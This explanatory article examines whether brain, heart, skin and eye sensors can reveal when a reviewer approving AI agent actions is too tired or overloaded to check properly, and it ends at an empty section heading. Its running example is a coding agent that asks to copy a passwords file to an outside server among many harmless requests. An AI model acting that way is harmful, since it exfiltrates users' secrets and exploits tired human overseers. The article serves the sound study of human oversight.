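# Measuring reviewers' workload and fatigue from body signals to judge whether human approval of AI outputs still means anything

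## What human sign-off requires and how workload and fatigue can undermine it

Many AI systems act only after a person approves. A coding agent, a language-model program that carries out long tasks by itself, asks its user before deleting a file. A hospital tool drafts a scan report, and a radiologist releases it. The recorded approval is a sign-off, and the person who gives it is the reviewer. A sign-off protects people only if the reviewer would have noticed a fault, and overloaded or tired people tend to notice less. Mental effort and fatigue also change signals from the brain, heart, skin and eyes. The question is whether sensor readings could show when a reviewer has stopped checking, and so which approvals are meaningful.

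Suppose a software engineer supervises a coding agent for an afternoon, and it asks her permission 200 times to do things like read a file, run the tests or install a library. All but one of the requests are harmless. The exception, which comes after three o'clock, would copy a file of passwords to an outside server. She is useful as a safeguard only if she refuses that request, even though it looks much like the others.

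*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt until they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving, a pattern known as approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both regard it as a core vulnerability. Network security has had the same problem for longer. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how analysts search long lists of alerts, most of them false, for the rare real attack.

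Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, give the example of a submarine technician on watch who monitors a security display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. A rootkit (hidden malicious software) can appear in the same list as a notice about old printer firmware, and some alerts are there from installation and never clear. The technician learns which kinds are almost always benign and closes them. This habit is rational given that history, but catastrophic when a real intrusion appears. The standard remedy is to send people only the riskiest or most uncertain cases. Conklin and colleagues object that this assumes a reviewer has the same capacity for every case.

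### Four conditions for a reviewer who is any use

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. They identify four conditions a person must meet to serve that purpose, and hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A dead stop button doesn't count.
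- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and some action that would avert it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any of the available courses of action and, having decided, follow through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

These conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues add that the first three together amount to moral responsibility. If exhaustion has taken away the engineer's self-control, then on this account she is no longer responsible for the miss. A company that keeps her at the approve button therefore has no safeguard and can't blame her for the error.

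*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports that the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, a week-long research meeting on the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, adopted the definition's four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) also uses them, and describes self-control as not being fatigued or drunk. This agreement is less independent than it looks, since the psychologist Markus Langer co-wrote the original paper and both later ones. Still, the definition is enough to show why fatigue matters, because a fatigued reviewer may not meet the self-control condition.

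Fatigue undermines oversight mainly by weakening self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of severe lack of sleep and of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Their overview of what helps and hinders oversight marks exhaustion as harmful to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, but not to causal power. These judgements are reasoned rather than measured. At four o'clock the engineer can still open the agent's script with one click, as she could at one o'clock, but she no longer does. Too many requests in too little time can have a similar effect, because time pressure reduces epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, when the chance to refuse passes before she has finished reading.

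Other failures have nothing to do with the reviewer's state. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, breaks the reviewer's job into preconditions. To monitor well, a person needs the relevant cues to be available, has to detect them, and has to interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. A body sensor could plausibly help assess detection, and perhaps interpretation a little, but not availability or authority. If the prompt reads "run setup script" and the screen doesn't show the line that sends off the passwords, a rested, attentive engineer will approve it with a steady pulse. So will an engineer who has calmly decided to please a manager who counts approvals per hour.

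Sensor readings that show no sign of fatigue or overload can therefore never prove that an approval was meaningful, but signs of either might still be a reason to doubt it. The sensors are worth testing for this more modest use.

### What can go wrong inside the reviewer

People use "tired" and "overloaded" for several different conditions, and a sensor that picks up one may miss another.

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. It can change quickly, as when the engineer's workload jumps because a long script arrives or a colleague starts talking to her, then drops a minute later. Mental fatigue is a lowered ability or willingness to sustain mental effort, and it builds up over the course of work. Sleepiness, the pull towards falling asleep, often accompanies fatigue, and some fatigue scales include it, but a person can have one without the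 other. A pharmacist interviewed for *Subjective Perceptions of Occupational Fatigue in Community Pharmacists* (Watterson and Chui, 2023) described the need for rest at the end of a day as "not fall asleep fatigue". A device that detects drooping eyelids could easily miss this kind of fatigue in a reviewer.

Fatigue has two forms. Active fatigue follows prolonged overload, as on a busy freeway, and passive fatigue follows long stretches of low demand, as on a straight, empty highway. Watterson and Chui found both among 39 community pharmacists in Wisconsin, whose work is fairly close to sign-off because it includes checking prescriptions. Some described the passive kind as "autopilot". One would reopen a prescription after checking it and not remember looking at the pills. In the accompanying survey, 32.5% said that on more than half of their working days in the previous two weeks they had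 at times forgotten whether they had completed a task. These are self-reports, and the study did not count dispensing errors. They do show that a trained checker can go through the steps of a check and record it, yet remember nothing about it.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare events the longer they keep watch. It is a fall in performance, which distinguishes it from fatigue, a condition of the person. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British radar operators were missing German submarines. According to Klein and Feltmate's review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), he found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.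 Sources disagree about when the decline begins. *Underload on the Road* reports that most of it occurs in the first 15 minutes and that it then levels off, while in *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, drivers in an automated car began to do worse on a detection task at about 40 minutes. There is probably no general limit on how long a person can review before their checking gets worse.

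Researchers also disagree about what declines. In signal detection theory, the usual framework here, each item gives the observer some evidence that it is a target, and the observer responds when that evidence passes a threshold. Detections can fall because the observer has become worse at telling targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity) or now requires more evidence before responding (a stricter criterion). Klein and Feltmate give weight to a third possibility, that the observer is not attending at all for stretches of the watch. This is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two, because a person who isn't looking produces neither correct detections nor false alarms.

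Fatigue could weaken an engineer's afternoon review of an AI agent's requests in three ways. A bad request may look more like the good ones than it would have at noon. She may have a slight doubt but approve the request anyway, because refusing means arguing with the agent. Or she may be clicking through approvals while thinking about dinner. A sensor that tracks alertness has a fair chance of detecting the third case, but it is much less clear what it would register in the second.

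The watch-keeping results may not fully carry over to approval work. Mackworth's observers looked for targets that appeared only briefly, but a request for approval usually stays on the screen until somebody answers it, so a reviewer whose attention lapses for ten seconds can still read it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate independent checking, and it can affect reviewers who aren't tired. Sterz and colleagues note that it becomes more likely as a system becomes more reliable, because reviewers' attention is then more useful elsewhere. A long run without bad consequences can turn it into what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness". A well-rested engineer who reviewed 5,000 harmless requests last week may approve the next one without checking it properly. The term "approval fatigue" is therefore slightly misleading. The Singapore Consensus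 describes habituation, in which people get used to the prompts and stop scrutinising them. If habituation is most of the problem, even a flawless fatigue detector could miss it.

### Why too little demand also harms checking

Research on partly automated cars suggests that a reviewer with little to do may not check well. Automation lowers the mental demand on drivers, yet they are slow to react when they have to resume control. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* concludes from such findings that lower demand does not necessarily improve attention and may reduce it. Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, appeal to the Yerkes-Dodson law, an old generalisation in psychology that performance is best at a moderate level of arousal and worse above or below it. Their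 example is air traffic control, where quiet, orderly periods alternate with sudden peaks.

AI review alternates between overload and underload in the same way. In an example of overload, Faas and colleagues gave domain experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of student tests, two exercises with 41 answers each, which leaves about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The engineer with her 199 harmless requests has the opposite complaint. Michael Hallsworth, a writer on behavioural science, observes in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that too much stimulus and too little can affect the same person on the same day, and call for almost opposite responses. Either a high or a low workload score can therefore indicate a problem. A low score may come from a reviewer who finds the task easy or from one who has stopped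 doing it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983 in "Ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation decay, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. They extend this to AI agents with the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence is developers' own reports, but the argument is plausible and the problem it describes goes beyond fatigue. Skill fades over months and rest doesn't restore it, so an engineer who no longer writes code may be wide awake and still unable to see what is wrong with a script.

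### Why people want a state monitor

A state monitor is a system that estimates a person's workload or fatigue from sensors. A more direct way to find out whether a reviewer is checking is to plant known faults among the outputs and count how many the reviewer stops. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that a miss could trigger a break or a change of task. But planted faults sample the reviewer's attention only now and then, and each one uses up some of it. Real faults are too rare to be a better guide. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", the state in which agents outpace the people checking them, can be under way long before any particular failure gets through. A state monitor would give continuous readings without needing any faults, real or planted.

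Body signals might also reveal fatigue before the reviewer notices it. Mental fatigue can build up unnoticed, as Grzeszczuk and colleagues point out, and the pharmacists in Watterson and Chui's study commonly noticed theirs only once they stopped, for instance when they sat down in the car to go home. Self-ratings can also be hard to collect. During a two-week stay in a simulated lunar base, even researchers directly involved in the experiment had trouble regularly completing short reports on their own condition.

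Conklin and colleagues call body sensors invasive, fragile or simply unacceptable on a submarine's watch floor. They would rather estimate the crew's workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of ships it is tracking, though they say this is a hypothesis still to be tested. Like body sensors, this method would estimate the reviewer's condition but would not show whether the reviewer would catch a fault.

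### From a signal to the worth of an approval

To get from a sensor to a verdict on a sign-off takes three inferences.

1. From signal to state. Does the change in heartbeat or brain activity really track workload or fatigue, or does it track the coffee, the warm room, the walk up the stairs?
2. From state to catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer detects and stops. Do reviewers in that state in fact miss more?
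3. From catch rate to the worth of an approval. If this reviewer is now catching less, what follows about the request she approved at 3:40?

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI agents, points out that people's own impressions, their behaviour, their physiology and their performance need not agree. A user can feel attentive and appear to evaluate the agent's work without examining the parts that need human judgement.

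The third step is the easiest to overlook, and a little arithmetic helps. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system, so the worth of an approval can be put as the drop in risk that it brings. Let p be the share of requests that are bad and c the catch rate, and suppose for simplicity that the reviewer never refuses a harmless request. Then the chance that an approved request is bad is

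p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

In the engineer's afternoon, p is 1 in 200, which would be the chance that an approved request is bad if nobody checked. If she catches 90% of bad requests when rested, that chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. If fatigue halves her catch rate to 45%, it is roughly 1 in 360. Her tired approvals are then more than five times as risky as her rested ones, which is a good reason to send her home. Yet any single tired approval is still almost certainly fine, because nearly all the requests were fine to begin with. Whether a warning at 3:40 justifies a second look at that one request depends on how much effort the second look takes and how much damage a bad request could do. These figures assume that the monitor is always right about her fatigue. The gap between rested and tired approvals shrinks with every mistaken reading, and it is also smaller on tasks that tired people check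 nearly as well as rested ones.

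## How brain, heart, skin and eye signals become a workload or fatigue score

Sensors measure workload and fatigue only indirectly. An electrode on the engineer's scalp picks up a voltage, a strap around her chest picks up a larger one, and a camera under her monitor films her eyes. To turn these readings into a score such as "workload 0.8", the designers of a state monitor choose which stretch of signal to use, what to compare it with and which past recordings to count as high workload, and much of the score's meaning depends on these choices.

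Each signal has a usual direction of change, though researchers have found exceptions to most of them.

| Signal | As workload rises | As fatigue builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal theta (EEG) | Up | Up |
| Parietal alpha (EEG) | Down | Up |
| Heart rate | Up | Down over the session |
| Heart rate variability | Down | Often up |
| Skin conductance | Higher level, more frequent responses | Lower, if arousal falls |
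| Breathing rate | Up | Down, if the person is drowsy |
| Pupil | Wider | Narrower and less steady |
| Blinks | Fewer on visual tasks | More |
| Eyelid closure | No settled direction | Up |
| Oxygen in the frontal cortex (fNIRS) | Up | Unsettled |

Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues (2020) collect most of these directions in a review for the US Army, *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*.

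### Brain waves and blood oxygen

Nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, produce electric currents. When many thousands of them are active in sync, an electrode on the scalp can detect their combined voltage, typically 5 to 20 millionths of a volt. The recording, called an EEG, mixes slow and fast waves. Software separates them by frequency and calculates the power in each band, which is roughly the square of the waves' height. Theta (4 to 8 cycles per second, or hertz), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (13 to 30) are the most important bands for measuring workload and fatigue.

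Theta at the front of the head is the most dependable sign of workload. In *An evaluation of mental workload with frontal EEG*, Wong and colleagues (2017) used a single-channel wireless device to record twenty people while they did arithmetic, tapped their fingers, mentally rotated shapes and judged whether strings of letters were words. Theta rose with difficulty in all four tasks. Alpha is strongest when a person is relaxed with closed eyes, and it usually weakens over the parietal area, towards the back of the head, when they start to concentrate.

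Designers often combine bands into one index. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded students who programmed with and without an AI assistant, and took frontal theta divided by parietal alpha as their main measure of mental load. Another common choice is the engagement index:

engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta)

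The engagement index, beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta, rests on a finding reported by Neubauer and colleagues that people absorbed in a task show more beta and less alpha and theta. But that conflicts with the finding that theta rises with workload, and the engagement index and the theta/alpha ratio can give conflicting results for the same person. Suppose the engineer's theta, alpha and beta power start at 6, 6 and 4 in arbitrary units. A hard script raises her theta to 9 and lowers her alpha to 5. Her theta/alpha ratio rises from 1 to 1.8, a sign of more workload, while her engagement index falls from 0.33 to 0.29, a sign of less engagement. If she gets tired instead, and theta and alpha both rise to 9, the ratio stays at 1 and only the engagement index changes, falling to 0.22. A monitor based on the theta/alpha ratio would miss this kind of fatigue.

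EEG also picks up signals that don't come from the brain. A blink produces 100 to 200 millionths of a volt at the front of the head (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Best Practices in EEG Analysis*). This is many times the size of the brain's own signal, and much of its power falls in the theta band, so a reviewer who blinks often because of dry eyes may appear to be thinking hard. Tension in the face and jaw adds power from about 20 hertz upwards, which overlaps with the beta band, so a reviewer who grits her teeth may look more engaged. Sweat adds slow drifts, and mains electricity adds a hum at 50 or 60 hertz.

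Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) tracks the blood supply to the cortex. A band on the forehead shines near-infrared light into the head and detects the light that returns. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb this light differently, so the device can estimate changes in oxygen near the surface of the brain. Active brain tissue receives more oxygenated blood. Burelli and colleagues cite studies in which activity in the front of the brain increased with the complexity of a programming task. However, the blood supply takes several seconds to respond, and hair, movement and blood flow in the scalp disturb the reading.

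### Heartbeat and breathing

Two sets of nerves adjust heart rate. The sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action, speed it up. The parasympathetic nerves, which act on the heart through the vagus nerve, slow it down and can do so from one beat to the next. The vagus nerve tends to be less active during mental effort, so the heart beats faster and the time between beats varies less.

An ECG shows a sharp spike each time the heart's main chambers contract, and the time from one spike to the next is the interbeat interval. A wristband can estimate the same interval from the pulse by shining light into the skin. Heart rate is 60,000 divided by the average interval in milliseconds. The most common measure of fast variability is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For N intervals RR₁ to RR_N,

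RMSSD = √[ ((RR₂ − RR₁)² + (RR₃ − RR₂)² + … + (RR_N − RR_(N−1))²) / (N − 1) ].

Suppose four successive intervals between heartbeats are 800, 820, 790 and 830 ms. The differences between successive intervals are 20, −30 and 40 ms, and their squares are 400, 900 and 1,600. The squares average about 967, and the square root of that average is about 31 ms. The heart rate over the same intervals is about 74 beats per minute.

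Neubauer and colleagues give a typical value of 42 ms, but the averages of the studies behind that figure range from 19 to 75 ms, so 31 ms may not be low. It is weak evidence about the engineer's workload unless the monitor also has her usual value.

Other measures split heart rate variation by frequency. The high-frequency part, from 0.15 to 0.4 hertz, mostly follows breathing, and the low-frequency part, from 0.04 to 0.15 hertz, reflects both sympathetic and parasympathetic nerve activity. Many studies use the ratio of low to high as a measure of the balance between the two systems, but Neubauer and colleagues call that interpretation controversial. RMSSD is easier to interpret because it mainly reflects vagus nerve activity.

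Breathing can indicate workload and fatigue, but it also affects heart measurements. An elastic chest band measures the rate, depth and regularity of breathing. Mental effort usually quickens breathing and drowsiness tends to slow it, but talking, sighing or shifting in a chair can easily hide either effect. The heart speeds up as a person inhales and slows as they exhale, so a few slow, deep breaths can raise heart rate variability with no change in workload. Neubauer and colleagues therefore recommend recording breathing alongside the heart, and they list posture, movement, age and fitness as other influences. An engineer who takes a phone call between approvals changes their breathing, posture and movement at once.

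### Skin

Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and the sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands. A sensor passes a weak current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers, palm or wrist, and measures the conductance in microsiemens. The signal has a slowly changing level, typically between 2 and 20 microsiemens, with brief responses of 0.1 to 1 microsiemens on top of it. A response starts one to four seconds after its cause and can take another ten seconds to fade by half. If two prompts arrive within five seconds of each other, their responses overlap and may be hard to separate.

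Higher workload tends to raise a person's skin conductance level and make skin conductance responses more frequent. But electrodermal activity shows only that a person is aroused. Neubauer and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to tell a response caused by attention from one caused by anxiety or anger, unless the researcher knows what the person was reacting to. Heat, movement and deep breaths also affect skin conductance.

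Skin responses to a repeated stimulus typically die out after two to eight presentations, so by the engineer's tenth near-identical prompt her skin may show no response, whether or not she is reading carefully. People also differ in lasting ways. Some have frequent spontaneous responses that are slow to die out, while others have few, and several studies found that vigilance declined more steeply in people with few. A quiet skin signal may therefore reflect a reviewer's lasting traits more than her current state.

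Burelli and colleagues declined to predict whether AI assistance would make brief skin responses more or less common. They reasoned that assistance should lower the programmer's sustained load, but that discovering an error in the AI's code could set off a burst of arousal. If so, a skin response during review might sometimes be a good sign, because it could mark the reviewer noticing a problem.

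### Eyes

An infrared camera can measure the pupil, blinks and eyelids without touching the reviewer. The pupil's diameter ranges from about 2 to 8 mm. Mental effort widens it by roughly 0.1 to 1 mm within a few seconds, but brightness can change it far more. When the reviewer switches from a dark terminal window to a white web page, her pupils shrink however hard she is thinking. Neubauer and colleagues found no widely accepted model that could correct for light while a person looks at complex, changing scenes. A sleepy person's pupils also fluctuate slowly in size, which gives a separate measure of sleepiness when recorded in the dark or in steady light.

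People hold back blinks when they need to take in visual detail, so blink rate tends to drop during demanding reading, but it can rise with load in physical or listening tasks. Reviewers read, so a falling blink rate is probably the sign of effort to look for. Burelli and colleagues counted a blink whenever the eye tracker lost the eye for 200 to 400 ms, so a quick glance away from the screen could be counted as a blink.

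The standard drowsiness measure, PERCLOS, is the proportion of time the eyelids are more than 80% closed. One set of cut-offs counts a person as awake below 7.5% and drowsy from 15%, and treats the range between as doubtful. Over one minute, 15% means the eyes were nearly shut for nine seconds. This is clear evidence of sleepiness, but the reviewer has already missed what was on the screen during those seconds. A camera may also mistake a downward look at the keyboard for a drooping eyelid.

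### When effort and fatigue look alike

Frontal theta is the clearest example of a signal that can reflect either workload or fatigue. *ICA-Derived EEG Correlates to Mental Fatigue, Effort, and Workload* reports that it rose with both workload and time on task during simulated air traffic control. The suggested explanation is that people make more mental effort to maintain their performance as they tire, so theta would track effort in both cases. *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* notes that other research has linked rising theta to greater difficulty and sustained concentration, but also to lower alertness.

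Alpha helps distinguish fatigue from workload in some studies but not in others. In the air traffic study, it rose with time on the task and fell with workload. This suggests that a person is tired if theta and alpha both rise, and working hard if theta rises while alpha falls. But *Effect of mental fatigue on the central nervous system* found that theta had risen and alpha had fallen, the usual pattern for workload, after sessions of a demanding memory task that left people clearly fatigued. In a multitasking experiment, *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates* found alpha higher under high workload at three electrodes. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that such results may occur because alpha can increase in brain areas that handle whatever the person is ignoring. Higher alpha may therefore accompany skilled, selective attention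 as well as a wandering mind.

Heart rate variability has a similar problem, and one experiment shows most of it. In *Enhanced cardiac vagal tone in mental fatigue* (Matuz, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021), 20 students spent about an hour and a half comparing each picture and spoken letter with the pair from two steps earlier, while another 21 watched documentaries. When the work began, RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability (here on a logarithmic scale), dropped relative to the documentary group, as expected from effort. It then climbed steadily over the session while heart rate fell, and students whose RMSSD climbed more tended to report more fatigue, with a correlation of 0.51. RMSSD rose again during the break afterwards.

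So a rise in the heart signal could mean that a person was tiring, had stopped to rest, or had stopped trying, since earlier research had linked a more active vagus nerve to disengagement from the task. Matuz and colleagues looked for signs of disengagement and found none. The students still slowed down after their mistakes, as people who care about getting it right tend to do. But that evidence came from the students' responses, and the heart signal alone could not have shown whether they were still trying.

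Studies also disagree on whether mental fatigue raises or lowers RMSSD. *The Impact of Mental Fatigue on the Accuracy of Penalty Kicks* reports that RMSSD fell in mentally fatigued college soccer players, and interprets this as a stress response. *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, a meta-analysis of 72 studies by Goodman, Collins and colleagues (2025), found RMSSD a quarter of a standard deviation higher in fatigued people than in controls, a difference small enough that the two groups overlap by about 90%. The result was no longer statistically significant when Goodman and colleagues used alternative estimates from the same studies. They also found that another measure of variability, the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats, went down. They had 49 sets of results for heart rate, but only ten for EEG, two for pupil size and one each for blinking and breathing.

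The same meta-analysis found a higher heart rate under mental fatigue, whereas the Army review associates fatigue with a lower one. Different comparisons probably explain the discrepancy. Most control groups in the meta-analysis watched videos or did an easier task. After an hour of hard mental work, someone may have a faster pulse than a person watching a video, but a slower pulse than when she started.

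*Mental fatigue impairs endurance performance in a time-to-exhaustion handgrip task* notes that fatigue shows itself differently depending on the strategy a person adopts, such as disengagement. An engineer who fights her tiredness and one who gives in to it may produce quite different readings, although both would call themselves tired. This is the most important distinction for sign-off, but no signal in the table identifies it reliably.

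### From a raw trace to a number

Analysis starts with cleaning the signals. For EEG, Razmara and colleagues describe filters that remove slow drift below about 0.1 to 1 hertz and fast noise above 30 or 40 hertz. Software then looks for bad electrodes, such as those that give a flat line for more than five seconds or correlate too weakly with the others, and replaces each one's signal with a weighted average of its neighbours' signals. Blinks need a different method because they share frequencies with theta. Independent component analysis (ICA) splits the recording into statistically separate sources, so that an analyst or a program can delete the one that looks like blinking and recombine the rest.

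A common guideline for ICA is to use at least 20 × k² samples for k electrodes. For 64 electrodes, that is 81,920 samples, or about five and a half minutes of recording at 250 samples a second. This is fine for analyzing a finished recording, but too long to wait for each score from a live monitor. A live monitor can use a faster method that compares short stretches of signal with a clean sample and rebuilds the parts that vary too much. If the threshold for rebuilding is too strict, the method removes brain activity along with the noise.

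Heartbeat data need cleaning because a single missed beat can distort RMSSD. Suppose the detector misses the spike between the 820 ms and 790 ms intervals in the earlier example. The sequence becomes 800, 1,610 and 830 ms, and RMSSD rises from 31 to about 795 ms. Burelli and colleagues discarded intervals shorter than 300 ms or longer than 2,000 ms, but that filter would have kept the false 1,610 ms interval. Their second filter, which removes beats that are out of line with the ones before, is meant to catch such errors.

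Next, the software cuts the signal into windows and calculates one set of values for each. Burelli and colleagues used 60-second windows with 80% overlap, so a new window began every 12 seconds and a 20-minute task could yield up to 96. *Feature Weight Driven Interactive Mutual Information Modeling for Heterogeneous Bio-Signal Fusion* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used 90-second samples starting every 3 seconds, which gave 171 samples per ten-minute task. Neighbouring samples were nearly identical, however, because they shared 87 of their 90 seconds.

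Longer windows give steadier values but blur events together. If the engineer approves five requests in a minute, a 60-second score covers all five and doesn't show which one was bad. Some measures also need more than a minute of data. The slowest waves in the low-frequency heart band last 25 seconds each, so a 60-second window holds only two full waves, and Neubauer and colleagues put the minimum recording at four minutes. Burelli and colleagues calculated the ratio of low- to high-frequency power in 60-second windows, so their values for it are somewhat suspect.

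The monitor then needs a personal baseline, because people differ so much at rest. Burelli and colleagues had each participant sit still for 30 seconds in front of a white page. They then expressed later skin conductance readings as z-scores, the number of baseline standard deviations above or below the baseline average. If the engineer averages 5 microsiemens at rest with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reading of 5.6 becomes +3. In research cited in *Fuzzy-Based Sensor Fusion for Cognitive Load Assessment in Inclusive Manufacturing Strategies* (Testa, Simeone and colleagues, 2025), watching calm videos or looking at a fixed point gave a steadier skin baseline than playing a very easy game. If the engineer is already exhausted during the baseline recording, the monitor compares her later readings with an exhausted state instead of a rested one.

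The software calculates features from each window, including theta power, heart rate, RMSSD and number of blinks. Zhang and colleagues extracted 2,416 features from the EEG and 103 from the ECG, with ten participants. With so many features and so few people, some features will match the workload levels by chance, so researchers usually select or weight them before going further. Neural networks can skip this step and learn their own features from the cleaned signal.

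Finally a classifier turns the features into a score. It is a formula whose weights an algorithm has adjusted to fit recordings that already carry labels such as "low" and "high". A very small one might use z-scores for theta, heart rate and RMSSD:

s = 1.0 × theta + 0.5 × heart rate − 0.5 × RMSSD − 1

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

With theta at +1, heart rate at +2 and RMSSD at −1, s is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Theta at +2.5 with heart rate and RMSSD at 0 also gives 0.82. The engineer could reach that score by working hard, getting tired, or blinking a lot when the EEG signal was poorly cleaned.

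Some systems use hand-written rules instead of trained weights. Testa and colleagues used fuzzy logic, in which a reading can be partly "medium" and partly "high", to estimate cognitive load during assembly work. The assumptions in such rules are easier to inspect and question than those in a neural network. Their system divides each heart rate reading by the person's average and counts a result well above or below 1 as higher load, so a drowsy worker's slow pulse would add to the workload score.

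### Combining sensors, and losing one

Since effort and fatigue overlap in every signal, designers combine several. Neubauer and colleagues argue that if theta, alpha and heart rate all depend on both effort and fatigue, but in different ways, the pattern across them may separate the two. Theta would rise in both cases, but falling alpha and a faster pulse would suggest effort, while rising alpha and a slower pulse would suggest fatigue. This approach is sensible, though a tired person who is trying hard would fall in between.

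Zhang and colleagues describe the standard ways to combine signals. In feature-level fusion, all the features go into one list for a single classifier, as in the small formula above. The classifier can learn to treat high theta differently depending on pulse, provided that its formula allows for such combinations. This method can mislead when a sensor drops out. Suppose the engineer's chest strap slips and the software fills the gap with zeros, which in z-scores stand for her resting value. Her score falls from 0.82 to 0.5, as if she had relaxed. A designer can avoid this by training a spare classifier for each set of sensors that might remain.

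Decision-level fusion gives each sensor its own classifier and combines the results, often by averaging. If the EEG classifier gives 0.9, the heart classifier 0.6 and the skin classifier 0.3, the average is 0.6. If the skin sensor fails, the monitor can continue with the other two, but the average jumps to 0.75 even though the reviewer's state hasn't changed. The separate classifiers also can't use combinations such as high theta with a slow pulse, because each receives data from only one sensor.

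Fusion of learned representations lies between these. A neural network turns the signals into internal codes and combines those codes before it reaches a decision. Gkikas, Arzate Cruz and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* that most such networks have a separate branch for each type of signal and require a fixed set of sensors. Their own network has no separate branches. It stacks 14 EEG channels with one channel each for heart, skin, breathing and blood oxygen, and learns from all 18 together in ten-second windows.

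The same design works for any of the 31 possible combinations of the five signals, which is useful when an employer is choosing which sensors to buy. It doesn't fully solve the problem of a sensor that fails during use. The width of the network's input depends on the number of channels, so a network trained on 18 channels needs substitute values for any that go missing. Designers can prepare a network for this by blanking out whole sensors at random during training. A loose sensor that still produces believable numbers is harder to handle, because the software may not detect the problem.

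### What the training labels make the score mean

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels it is trained on, and most laboratory studies base those labels on the difficulty of the task. Zhang and colleagues used the n-back task, in which a person watches a sequence of positions and presses a key when the current one matches the position n steps earlier. They labelled 1-back as low workload, 2-back as medium and 3-back as high. Gkikas and colleagues used easy and hard versions of arithmetic problems, abstract puzzles and a video game.

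Such labels are easy to produce and don't depend on anyone's opinion. But they describe the task, and two people can respond to the same task very differently. Someone who gives up on the 3-back and stares at the screen still gets the label "high workload". A classifier trained on these labels can also pick up any other difference between the versions, such as the extra hand movement a harder game needs. Strictly speaking, a score of 0.8 from such a classifier means that the signals resemble recordings from the harder version of a particular task.

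Fatigue studies often use time in the same way, labelling the first block "fresh" and the last "tired". Anything that drifts over a session then counts as fatigue, including the effects of drying electrode gel and a warming room. In Matuz and colleagues' study, several heart rate variability measures also rose in the comparison group, who only watched documentaries, although less than in those who worked.

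The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task they have just finished for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Burelli and colleagues used scales from 0 to 20, on which a simple average gives the overall score. (The original method also lets people weight the six scales by importance.) Different kinds of workload can produce the same average. Suppose the engineer rates one afternoon 8, 1, 18, 6, 9 and 18 in that order, and another 18, 1, 8, 8, 18 and 7. Both average 10, but she was rushed and annoyed in the first and thinking hard in the second.

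A questionnaire also gives one answer for a whole stretch of work. If a designer uses it to label a 20-minute task, all 96 overlapping windows get the same label, including those recorded while the person was waiting for a program to run. The labels depend on the cut-off too. Burelli and colleagues split NASA-TLX scores into high and low at the median, so about half the scores would have counted as high even if everyone had found the work easy.

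The remaining source of labels is performance, which is the closest to what a reviewer's sign-off depends on. A designer can label windows by errors, missed targets or slow responses. But performance can stay steady while the person's condition worsens, and poor performance can also come from a harder task or a lack of skill.

In Matuz and colleagues' experiment, the students felt far more fatigued after an hour and a half and their reaction times had become more erratic, but their combined score for speed and accuracy had not declined. A monitor trained on their questionnaires would classify the last block as fatigued, while one trained on their combined scores would rate it at least as good as the first. Even if each monitor matched its own labels perfectly, the two would give opposite advice to an employer who wanted to know whether the engineer was still catching bad requests.

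## Laboratory experiments on recognising workload from combined signals

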